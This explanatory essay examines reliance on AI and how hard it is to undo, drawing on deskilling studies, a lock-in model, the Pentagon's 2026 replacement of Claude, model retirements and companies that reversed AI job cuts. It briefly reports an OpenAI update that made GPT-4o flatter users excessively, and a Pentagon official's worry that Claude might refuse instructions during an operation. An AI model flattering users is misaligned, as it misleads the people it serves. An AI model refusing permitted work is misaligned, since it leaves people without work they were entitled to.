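CodeRabbit, which sells a code review tool, found 1.7 times as many problems in AI-generated pull requests as in those written by people. It has an interest in that result, but researchers at Singapore Management University also concluded in April that AI-generated code can bring long-term maintenance costs.

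The programmer James Shore argues that anyone who writes code twice as fast must also halve the time it takes to maintain that code, or maintenance will use up the time saved. A small model shows how this affects a team that stops using AI. Suppose the team has 10,000 working hours a year and a program of 4,000 modules. By hand, a new module takes ten hours to write, and each existing module needs one hour of upkeep a year. The team does the upkeep first and spends the remaining hours on new modules. After five years of using AI, it has to work without it.

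| How the team worked for five years | Modules after five years | Hours a year left for new work by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 6,457 | 3,543 |
| AI halved writing time | 8,034 | 1,966 |
| AI halved writing time and upkeep | 10,552 | none (552 short) |

The team in the last row has followed Shore's advice and does very well as long as it keeps the AI. It is also the only one that can't give up AI without hiring more people or scrapping some of its software, because its program now needs more upkeep than its people can give by hand. Real firms are probably still far from this point. In the model, AI doubles the speed of writing code, whereas Chen and Stratton measured 30 per cent more code, and much of that had trouble getting through review.

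Deadlines could have a similar effect. Once agents have let a firm ship a new feature every month and customers expect that pace, a return to one every two months would look like a failure. But if finished output has risen by 12 per cent at most, few firms can have promised much faster delivery as a result.

Chen and Stratton's results suggest that a typical firm could withdraw its coding agents without losing much finished work. For now, keeping its staff may be harder. Developers who turned down METR's pay rather than code without AI might also leave an employer that took it away, and they could move to competitors that still offered it.

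## Loss of skill when AI does the work

A software firm can fall back on its engineers only if they can still write good code without AI, and they can lose that skill even if they stay at the firm.

Experts who stop practising may lose some of their skill, while newcomers who have always had AI may never learn it. An expert who is out of practice might recover in weeks, but a newcomer needs the whole training and somebody to teach it. In a hospital where AI has read the X-rays for ten years, the older radiologists might be able to take over from it when the younger ones could not, and the hospital would lose that fallback as the older ones retired. It might not notice the problem until then, because both groups do good work while the AI is running.

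### Experts in colonoscopy

The most discussed evidence of experts losing skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, some of which would otherwise turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible growths on the video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days and not on others. Zhou (2025) summarises their results in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. In the three months before the software arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 done without AI. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and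 had 28 years' experience on average. Fortune (2025) reported that Romańczyk was surprised and suspected the doctors had come to rely too much on the AI.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that the AI caused the fall, because anything else that changed that winter could have caused it. The later group of patients included more men, who have more adenomas, so the rate should have risen. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou worries mainly that the researchers did not report exactly how patients ended up in the group without AI, or how long the doctors spent looking. An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of lost skill among clinicians only in this study.

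In a Norwegian trial, 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
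|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced (any adenoma) | 28.4% | not compared | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, 6 experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced (polyp of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group got significantly worse. For the experienced doctors, the data rule out a loss as large as the Polish one but not a smaller one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish loss may be temporary, because they measured skill after doctors no longer had the AI, while the Polish team measured it when doctors were still using AI on other patients. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without it. The two studies counted different things, too. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so any polyps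 they missed were probably small, and the Norwegian trial did not count the smallest polyps.

Okumura and colleagues, a Japanese-led team, followed doctors over three years and more than 4,700 matched cases and found that their performance in colonoscopies without AI did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls the result reassuring but notes that the study took place at a single centre and that the team included developers of the software.

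In colonoscopy, any loss of skill among experts looks modest and probably reversible. The software only points things out, and the doctor still steers the camera, examines the bowel and decides what to remove. Zhou's clinic at Stanford tried such a system for three months, saw no improvement and did not keep it. Loss of skill would not have made it hard to stop using the system.

### Newcomers who learn with AI

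The evidence on newcomers is more worrying, and much of it comes from randomised trials. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and the rest had no assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 17 percentage points lower and had not completed the tasks significantly faster.

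Most participants had programmed for at least four years, so experienced people can also fail to learn something new. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. People also need to find errors when they check an AI's work.

Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. The groups that had it write or repair their code averaged between 24 and 39 per cent, and those that asked it to explain things averaged between 65 and 86 per cent. Each group had only two to seven members, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious may have been better learners anyway. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so the study didn't test whether the AI group would have caught up with another day's work. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, which leave people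 less to think about.

Some apparent loss of skill may be a loss of persistence. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems, let some of them use GPT-5 for all but the last three, and then removed it without warning. The AI group solved 57 per cent of those three, against 74 per cent for people who had worked alone. This comparison was flawed because the experiment excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but not those who had copied the AI's answers. A second experiment used a test beforehand instead, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent. People are unlikely to forget fractions in a quarter of an hour, so the participants, whose pay did not depend on correct answers, had more likely become less willing to work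 the problems out.

Over longer periods, the results depend on what the AI does for the learner. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with nearly 1,000 high-school pupils. Practice scores in maths rose by 48 per cent with a chatbot that gave answers and by 127 per cent with a tutor program that guided pupils through the problem. In the exam, which pupils took without AI, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent below pupils who had never used AI, while the tutor group did no worse than those pupils.

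A much larger observational study of 26,811 pupils in one Chinese county found a similar pattern. Among pupils who used AI, homework marks rose by 18 per cent and closed-book exam marks were 20 per cent lower, according to 极客公园's *越会用AI的人，学习能力退化得越快* (2026). These pupils chose to use AI, and those already losing interest may have been more likely to have a chatbot do their homework.

The best trial with professionals found that some of them gained skill from using AI. The economist David Autor and six Google researchers gave patent lawyers at 11 American firms an AI drafting tool for three months and compared them with colleagues who had none. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, reports that 91 of the 133 lawyers completed the study. Drafts written with AI were better. Everyone then corrected a patent without AI, and senior lawyers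 who had used the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than seniors who had not, enough to move an average lawyer to about the 67th percentile. Juniors, who had under seven years' experience, gained nothing on average, but more of those who had used the tool did very well and more did badly than among juniors without it.

The researchers suspect that AI speeds up learning for some juniors and replaces it for others. Their evidence comes from only 24 juniors who did the test without AI, seven of them in the comparison group, according to the Korean summary *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). The summary also notes that Google paid for the study and supplied the tool.

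Other studies found no harm to beginners. University of Minnesota law students who used AI early in a project did better later without it, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Midwest Frontier AI points out that the comparison group also had AI, though only for the final edit. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies on their own afterwards, but the study included only six doctors. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, recounts that call-centre workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during its outages than before they had it.

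### The enrichment paradox model

All these experiments are too short to show what happens after ten years. Park, Kim and Han (2026) tried to work that out in *The enrichment paradox*, using a model in which two quantities change together. H is people's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of work they delegate to AI.

change in H = α (H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − β H D

change in D = γ (K − H)(1 − D) D + δ D² (1 − D)

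The first term of the skill equation is learning, which happens at speed α and only on the work people still do themselves (1 − D). The second term is forgetting, which happens at speed β and increases with delegation. In the delegation equation, K is how good the AI is. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K above H), and δ sets how much more they delegate when others do.

For any K below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes. People either keep their full skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and have no skill. Which outcome a group reaches depends on where it starts, much as an early lead decides the winner in Arthur's model.

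Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people with small random differences and found that a slightly better AI could make them much worse at the task. Average skill stayed above 0.80 as long as K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. Park and colleagues call this the enrichment paradox, after a finding in ecology that richer food can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

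In the model, recovery is slow because learning builds on existing skill. If people stop delegating altogether, the learning term equals α (H + 0.01)(1 − H), where H is skill and 0.01 is the value Park and colleagues chose for ε, the ability to relearn from nothing. The term is 0.255α at half skill but only 0.02α at a skill of 0.01, so learning is about 13 times slower. They conclude that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

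That conclusion depends on the rates used in the model. Park and colleagues fitted the model to maths scores from PISA, an international school test, in 15 countries, and got an α of 0.013 and a β of 0.004. If those are yearly rates, people would lose about 4 per cent of their skill after ten years of complete delegation and could regain it in about eight years. Recovery would take centuries only if people lost skill much faster than that and still relearned it at the fitted rate.

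The school scores are the best evidence, but they don't directly measure skill lost by delegating work to AI. The fit uses the share of people with internet access to represent delegation, and scores can fall for many reasons. Park and colleagues also estimated forgetting speeds from four studies, including the Polish one, but each study supplied only one data point, and a formula with an adjustable speed can be made to fit any single point. For aviation, they treated 38 per cent of pilots failing a test as a 38 per cent loss of skill.

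The threshold and the two stable outcomes come from the form of the equations, not from those data. The value of 0.85 comes from the simulation and varies from about 0.82 to 0.92 with the settings. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and name two predictions that would test the model. As AI improves, skill should collapse suddenly instead of declining gradually, and people whose skill has fallen far enough should not recover when the AI is taken away. The Norwegian trial can't test the second prediction because its doctors hadn't lost any skill.

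The model also assumes that people learn nothing from work they delegate. The senior patent lawyers and the pupils with the guided tutor learned while using AI, or at least lost no skill, so the model overestimates their loss of skill.

### Dependence as a safety problem

*Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that AI safety research should treat dependence itself as a danger. It defines lock-in as excessive reliance that makes people lose their skills and their ability to manage alone. Its scenarios cover individuals, societies and countries, ranging from a person gradually losing skills to a country's infrastructure failing when an AI service breaks down or a conflict cuts it off.

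The paper reasons from scenarios and contains no measurements, but it adds a case that the reversal condition leaves out, in which the AI becomes unavailable without anyone deciding to withdraw it. A firm that chooses withdrawal can spend six months retraining its staff first, while a firm whose supplier is suddenly cut off has to manage from the first day with whatever skill its staff still have.

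One reply is that people have lost many skills without missing them. Most people can't extract a square root by hand and don't need to. If AI does a task better and is always available, returning the task to people would not be an improvement, so by definition there is no lock-in. People can also use the time saved to learn something more useful. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports that Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, hopes awareness of the problem will make people think about which skills to keep and which to outsource.

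This is right for many skills. Yao accepts that routine skill loss looks harmless while AI is reliable and available, but points out that the argument fails when AI is unavailable or gets a task wrong and somebody has to notice. Park and colleagues add that moving on to another skill helps only until AI can do that one too.

Whether a skill is worth keeping depends partly on whether practice costs less than the losses it prevents. Suppose a translation agency would have to spend 100,000 a year to keep its staff in practice, and that this would prevent a loss of 400,000 in a long outage. If it expects one such outage every ten years, practice saves an average of 40,000 a year and isn't worth the money. Practice could be worth paying for at a hospital, but patients would bear much of the harm from an outage, so the hospital might let the skill go when it shouldn't.

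### How pilots keep flying by hand

Airlines have to make sure their pilots can still fly by hand, because an autopilot may disconnect in mid-flight and give them seconds to take over. American rules require an airline pilot to have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. Since 2019 they have also required simulator training that includes flying departures and arrivals by hand. The Federal Aviation Administration recommends but does not require more manual flying on ordinary flights, when pilots have little else to do.

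People seem to keep the skills they practise. Park and colleagues cite research by Casner and Schooler in which pilots kept their manual skills well but got worse at the thinking that automation had taken over, such as tracking the aircraft's position. They also cite Haslbeck and Hoermann, who found that automation erodes fine motor skill too, so a few minutes of hand flying per flight may not be enough to maintain even that skill.

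Flying by hand on a scheduled flight takes up little beyond the pilots' attention. Simulator sessions take pilots off the schedule, but four days of them in a 200-day working year would use only 2 per cent of a pilot's working time.

Practising without AI could reduce output more in office work. Park and colleagues propose one day a week without AI and estimate that it would cut that day's output by about 20 per cent, or the week's by 4 per cent. One developer told METR that AI could do a 20-hour task in two hours. For work like that, a day by hand would produce a tenth as much, and the week's output would fall by 18 per cent. In Park and colleagues' simulation with a K of 0.9, one day a week without AI raises average skill from 0.16 to 0.31, which still leaves people far below where they started.

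Even frequent practice may not be enough to preserve a skill. The Polish doctors kept doing some colonoscopies without AI throughout the study, but they found fewer adenomas in them than they had before AI was introduced.

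## Replacing one AI model with another

When an organisation replaces one AI model with another, its staff's old skills matter less because a machine still does the task, but the organisation has to pay to rebuild whatever people had adapted to the first model. In 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), working to a deadline, replaced Anthropic's model, Claude, with models from other companies in a little over seven months.

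### How the Pentagon came to depend on Claude

In November 2024 Anthropic, the data-analysis company Palantir and Amazon's cloud division announced that they would bring Claude to defence and intelligence agencies on classified networks, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Until early 2026 no other AI model was authorised for classified work. Claude's main task was to sift intelligence reports, find patterns and summarise them, according to a source cited in CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. It also ran inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the military uses for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, and staff across the Pentagon wrote software with Claude Code.

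The Pentagon's leaders seem to have noticed this dependence only in January, after American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, wondered what would happen if the software refused an instruction during the next operation. Michael recalls telling the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, that they relied on one supplier and had no alternative (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'*).

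Anthropic wanted its contract with the Pentagon to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on using Claude for any lawful purpose. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on them, as Fortune (2026) reported. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually applies to suppliers from hostile countries. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and the military used Claude in that war while preparing to remove it.

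### Seven months to remove it

The deadline moved twice. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traces the changes through internal memos, the source of most of the dates below.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Deadline for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban | 27 August |
| 6 March | A memo gives the whole department 180 days | 2 September |
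| 2 April | A nearly identical memo starts the 180 days again | 29 September |
| 21 May | The Air Force issues its own order | |
| 9 July | The Air Force's research laboratory writes to its contractors | 1 September for them |
| 10 September | Michael says that about 90 per cent has moved | end of September |
| 5 October | An official says that the department has stopped using Anthropic's products | |

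Genbeta counts from the original August deadline and says nobody has explained the extra month. The second memo explains most of it, since the end came only six days after the September deadline. Paperwork also took up much of the time. The Air Force took seven weeks to turn the April memo into an order less than a page long. When the Air Force's research laboratory sent its July letter, 98 of the 180 days had passed, though some contractors had heard earlier.

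Many of the people who had to replace Claude didn't want to. Staff and contractors told Reuters, in a report carried by Air Force Times, that they considered Claude better than the alternatives, and one contractor complained that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff delayed the switch because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, hoping Anthropic and the government would settle.

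Betting that the ban will be lifted can be sensible. Suppose an office can rebuild its tools now for 100,000 dollars, or wait and rebuild them in a hurry for 150,000 if the ban stands. If it thinks the ban has an even chance of being lifted, waiting costs 75,000 on average. The courts gave offices some reason to hope. Anthropic had sued under two different laws, and in late August a district judge called the government's actions "illegal and baseless". On 25 September an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in the other case (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anyone who rebuilt quickly risked having to undo the work if the courts overturned the ban.

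Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, had told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. The Pentagon needed about six months. It probably helped that Maven and other systems stayed in place and only the model inside them changed, that the order came from the president, and that OpenAI had signed a deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting. Most agencies that want to change supplier have none of these advantages.

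Accounts conflict on when Maven stopped using Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said on 10 September that all of Maven's work had moved "months ago". But former officials and contractors told the BBC that the military used Claude until late September for analysis, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran, and Genbeta reports that Maven still used it more than a month after the August deadline. Michael spoke on the record but had a reason to make the change look quick. Most of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and some had left the department. Both accounts could be nearly right if Palantir had put other models into Maven by the summer while some users kept older workflows that ran on Claude, but that is a guess.

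Ferreira (2026), in *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic*, reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude completely. Six days later Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the change had not affected operations. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reported that Sankar listed models from xAI, OpenAI and Google among the replacements, along with some whose weights anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

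### The task stayed with AI

In the spring some staff went back to older methods. An official told Reuters that people were using Microsoft Excel to search large sets of data by hand, which Claude had previously done. The department never planned to return this work to people permanently, and it was adding other AI tools while it removed Claude. On 31 August, Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, an unclassified service for more than 3 million staff and contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). One official with access to the service refuses to look at a team member's work unless they have run it through AI at least once.

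Sankar's figures may explain why nobody proposed withdrawal. He said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. Palantir sells the software, so the comparison may exaggerate its benefit. If the figures are roughly right, a military that wanted to strike 1,000 targets every day without AI would need 14 such teams, or 700 planners, working in rotation. The Pentagon could find that many people, but each plan would be two weeks old by the time aircraft took off. In March the retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with perhaps less than four hours between one strike and the next. If it went back to planning by hand, it would have to fight much more slowly.

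The Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic therefore ended within the year, while its dependence on AI probably grew. Michael now says relying on one model is a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier can fall behind its competitors. Having several suppliers also gives each one less power to refuse, but they can still set conditions. OpenAI, for example, first accepted the Pentagon's terms, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash from staff and the public.

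The case is better evidence of switching costs than of lock-in, because many users thought they were moving to something worse. It shows that a determined decision-maker can force a change through when other people do the rebuilding.

### What people have to rebuild

Changing the model itself can take minutes, but most of the work is in what surrounds it. A source close to Palantir told *Scientific American* ("How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?") that it was simple to take one model out and install another.

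People adjust a prompt, the written instruction to a model, until it gets the result they want, but the same prompt can produce something different from another model. For example, an office might ask a model for the date, place and source of each report and use a small program to copy the answers into a database. If a new model writes dates in another format, the program may stop working or file reports under the wrong day. Maven contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, so Palantir had to rebuild parts of its software. In March, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, was still saying that its products would "probably" work with other models in future, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Looks to Expand Beyond Anthropic After Pentagon Spat* (2026).

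Agents are harder to move than single prompts because they take many steps and each step depends on the last. Pentagon developers told Reuters that they would lose agents they had built to search vast amounts of data. A new service's features also matter. Work that takes one official four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with a private Claude subscription. The official blames GenAI.mil more than its models, because the platform did not let people build agents or connect the AI to their email.

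An organisation also has to test the new model on its own work, because two models with the same average score can make different mistakes. Suppose the old and new models each misread 50 of every 1,000 reports, and their mistakes are independent. Then about 47 of the new model's 50 mistakes will be in reports that the old one read correctly. Staff who knew which of the old model's answers to distrust may have caught 40 of its 50 mistakes. If they catch only 20 of the new model's, the number they miss rises from 10 to 30, even though the new model is just as accurate.

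Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, expects this problem to be worst early on, when people are still checking for Claude's mistakes but its replacement makes different ones. The heaviest users have the most to relearn. Kahn also calls the approvals for new software on a classified network "excruciating" and says that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

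Before replacing a model, an organisation has to find out where it uses it. Software companies build on each other's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it rents sends text to Claude. The Air Force's laboratory gave contractors about three weeks to find and report every use of Anthropic's products. Hegseth's original announcement would have barred the Pentagon's suppliers from any business with Anthropic, so they would have had to search their whole companies. By then, the Pentagon had narrowed it to cover only their work on defence contracts.

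### What companies know about their suppliers

IBM's *Limited Control and Rising Dependencies Leave Enterprises Exposed* (2026) reports a survey of 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries, which IBM ran with Oxford Economics between February and April. Of these executives, 71 per cent said that changing their main AI supplier or model would be difficult, and 91 per cent did not fully understand how their organisation depended on suppliers, models and infrastructure. They reported an average of six AI-related disruptions in two years, mostly caused by suppliers, and 81 per cent said that a seven-day outage would do severe or critical harm.

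IBM sells consulting and cloud services to companies with these worries, and the survey measures opinions, not what a change costs. IBM's press release also describes the benefit of good preparation in two ways. According to the summary, the best-prepared firms protected more than half of their operating profit from disruptions. According to the text, they protected 55 per cent more than other firms, which could be true even if both groups protected very little.

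Some 73 per cent of organisations in IBM's survey described their AI as intentionally multi-vendor, so at least 44 per cent must both use several suppliers and find it difficult to change the main one. The usual reasons for having several suppliers were that departments chose their own and that needs differed between countries. A firm whose lawyers use one model and whose sales staff use another has two suppliers, but neither is a ready replacement for the other.

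Suppose a firm's two departments use different AI suppliers, and each supplier fails 1 per cent of the time, independently of the other. At least one department is then without AI about 2 per cent of the time, twice as often as if both used the same supplier, though usually only half the firm is affected. If each department can switch to the other's model, they lose AI only when both suppliers fail, which happens 0.01 per cent of the time. To be able to switch, the firm must keep tested prompts and approvals for both models, which costs money every month. In the survey, 72 per cent said they would accept 20 per cent higher costs for more flexibility, but the question was hypothetical.

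A well-documented outage shows how far real failures are from the seven-day scenario. On 11 December 2024 ChatGPT, OpenAI's video generator Sora and the service through which other companies use its models were down or badly impaired for more than four hours. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, engineers had installed new monitoring software on all its groups of servers. The software sent so many requests to the control plane, which manages the servers, that the control plane failed in the largest groups. Servers could then no longer find one another, but stored addresses hid the problem for some minutes while the installation continued. The engineers quickly identified the cause, but they needed the failed control plane to remove the software.

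Most firms would lose an afternoon's work if they lost access to a model for four hours. A seven-day break looks more like the result of a legal dispute or bankruptcy than of a technical fault. In 2023, for example, Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT for four weeks. Anthropic's customers in the Pentagon, by contrast, had months to prepare.

### Whether AI makes changing easier

AI may itself make it easier to switch suppliers. *AI Just Broke Vendor Lock-in* (Sobrado, 2026) argues that switching used to be so painful that suppliers could become lazy, and that customers can now bargain harder because AI does the tedious part. This is plausible for rewriting prompts, converting data and repairing connections between programs, and developers already change coding tools with little trouble. Sankar also attributes Palantir's commercial growth to customers' wish to choose and switch models, though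 Palantir profits from that wish.

But AI can't do much to speed up the slowest steps. Suppose a change takes 40 weeks, with 12 for rewriting, 8 for testing and 20 for waiting for approval. If AI cuts the rewriting to 2 weeks, the change still takes 30. An office that loses its AI tools may also lose the help it would have used to switch, as Pentagon developers did when they had to give up Claude Code. And a firm that can easily replace its model has less reason to keep people who can work without one as a fallback.

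### When the supplier withdraws a model

Customers may also have to switch models because the supplier retires the one they use. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's standard model, from the menu. Many users protested. Some had built routines around GPT-4o, others preferred its warmer manner, and some said they had lost a friend. Within about a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back for paying subscribers, and it returned within days.

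OpenAI could reverse the change quickly because it still had the old model and needed only computers to run it on. Unhappy subscribers could also cancel, so the company bore part of the harm. This pressure had weakened by the time OpenAI tried again. It gave two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. By then its newer models had settings for a warmer tone.

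More people would have liked to keep GPT-4o than the 0.1 per cent who still chose it each day, because OpenAI had earlier limited it to subscribers, who had to pick it from a menu. Even so, with hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT, 0.1 per cent was several hundred thousand people. They could not keep a copy, because OpenAI had never released the model's weights.

### Models that nobody can recall

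Most commercial suppliers keep a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, on their own computers, where they can alter or switch off the only version. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter people excessively. The company began removing the update three days later, and every user got the correction without doing anything.

If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The company can delete the weights from its website and change the licence for later versions, but it can't withdraw existing copies, which people may already have altered and republished. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers. Somebody posted them on a file-sharing network about a week later, and Meta's takedown requests did not get the copies back.

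Users can keep running a downloaded model even if its supplier retires it or the maker's data centre fails. But this also removes the easiest way to replace an unsafe model. If researchers find that a downloadable model gives dangerous help, its maker can publish a corrected version, but each user must choose to install it, and those who want the dangerous help will not.

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees warned that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models. According to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, their report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the code editor Cursor, and attributes the trend to low prices, good performance and easy customisation. The chairs consider this adoption a security risk that would take years to undo. They want to keep the models out of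 federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American alternatives.

The Pentagon's seven months suggest that a single organisation under orders can move faster than that. But nobody has a list of everyone in the economy who uses these models, or the power to order them all to stop, and firms that have trained a model further on their own data would have to repeat that training on its replacement. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers, however, can often install a different one with the same software, and the Chinese government could not switch off the copy it has. The chairs' estimate therefore depends largely on whether American developers offer downloadable models that are as cheap and as good. If they do, many firms could switch for commercial reasons, without an order.

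## Companies that brought people back

Several companies that replaced people with AI changed course within weeks or months, and it cost them little. Such decisions should be much harder to undo than the withdrawal of GPT-4o, because dismissed staff find other jobs, while OpenAI still had a copy of the model and could restore it within days. In most of these cases the company kept using the AI, often for most of the same work.

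### Klarna's customer service

In February 2024, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, launched a customer service chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. In its first month the bot handled 2.3 million chats, two thirds of the total, and Klarna estimated that it did the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the company had needed 3,000 agents on average and now needed a little over 2,000. The agents all worked for outside suppliers, so Klarna could use fewer of them without dismissing any of its own employees.

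In May 2025, fifteen months after the launch, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that Klarna had given too much weight to cost and that the result was "lower quality". The company started a pilot with freelance agents who work from home when they choose. The trade publication CX Dive described this as turning back to people. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later told CX Dive (2025) that customers had complained of generic answers and that the bot could not handle complicated questions.

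Klarna's own figures, however, showed no drop in satisfaction after the launch and rated the bot on a par with human agents. Both accounts can be true, because the bot gets the simple questions. Suppose human agents satisfy 90 per cent of customers with simple questions and 70 per cent of those with difficult ones. If the bot takes all the simple questions and satisfies 70 per cent of those customers, it scores the same as the human agents, who now handle only difficult questions, even though they would have satisfied 90 per cent of the bot's customers.

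The bot still handled two thirds of enquiries, and the new freelancers were not taking work back from it. One aim of the pilot was to replace the thousands of outsourced agents, so Klarna was mostly replacing some human agents with others. It also promised that customers could always reach a person, but Siemiatkowski had already called that option important at the bot's launch. About a week after the first reports, he said in *Klarna CEO* (Kantrowitz, 2025) that the bot was getting more work. For example, it could now tell customers why Klarna had refused them a service, which the first version could not do.

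By Klarna's count, the bot was doing the work of 800 people in May 2025 and 853 in November. The company's spending on customer service and operations rose from 42 million dollars in the third quarter of 2024 to 50 million a year later. It rose again from 51 million in the second quarter of 2025 to 58 million a year later, according to Klarna (2026). Revenue grew faster than this spending, which fell from about 5.90 to 5.50 dollars per 100 dollars of revenue in the first comparison and from 6.20 to 5.60 in the second. The increases may therefore reflect Klarna's growth rather than the cost of bringing people back, but Klarna doesn't publish how much of the money pays for human agents.

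### Commonwealth Bank's voice bot

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot was answering calls. The bank had expected the bot to reduce calls by 2,000 a week, but calls increased, according to The Market Online's *‘Not redundant’: CBA walks back AI-led job cuts after workload misfire* (2025). The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains* reports that managers were offering overtime and putting team leaders on the phones while the bank claimed that call volumes were falling.

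The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, and in August, about a month after the announcement, the bank reversed its decision. The bank told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The 45 people could keep their jobs, move elsewhere in the bank or take the redundancy pay.

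The plan would look doubtful even if the bot had performed as expected. For 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine each per working day. Ten people could handle all 2,000 if each answered 40 a day. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45, but it has not published them.

The bank apologised for the redundancies but not for the voice bot. It reversed the staffing decision it had based on the bot, and needed only a letter to do so because the staff had not yet left.

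### Drive-through orders at McDonald's

McDonald's began testing automated order-taking at its American drive-throughs with IBM in 2021. That year its chief executive, Chris Kempczinski, said the system got about 85 per cent of orders right in ten Chicago restaurants and staff had to help with about one order in five. By 2024 the test covered more than 100 restaurants, and customers were posting videos of the system adding bacon to ice cream or ringing up hundreds of dollars' worth of chicken nuggets.

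In June 2024 McDonald's told its franchisees that it was ending its test of AI voice ordering at drive-throughs and that they should switch the system off by 26 July. People went back to taking the orders, but the reversal was small because fewer than one in a hundred of the chain's American restaurants had the system, and the staff who replaced it already worked there. McDonald's said it still expected voice ordering to be part of its future. It had signed a wider technology agreement with Google some months earlier, and by 2025 it was again planning AI for its drive-throughs.

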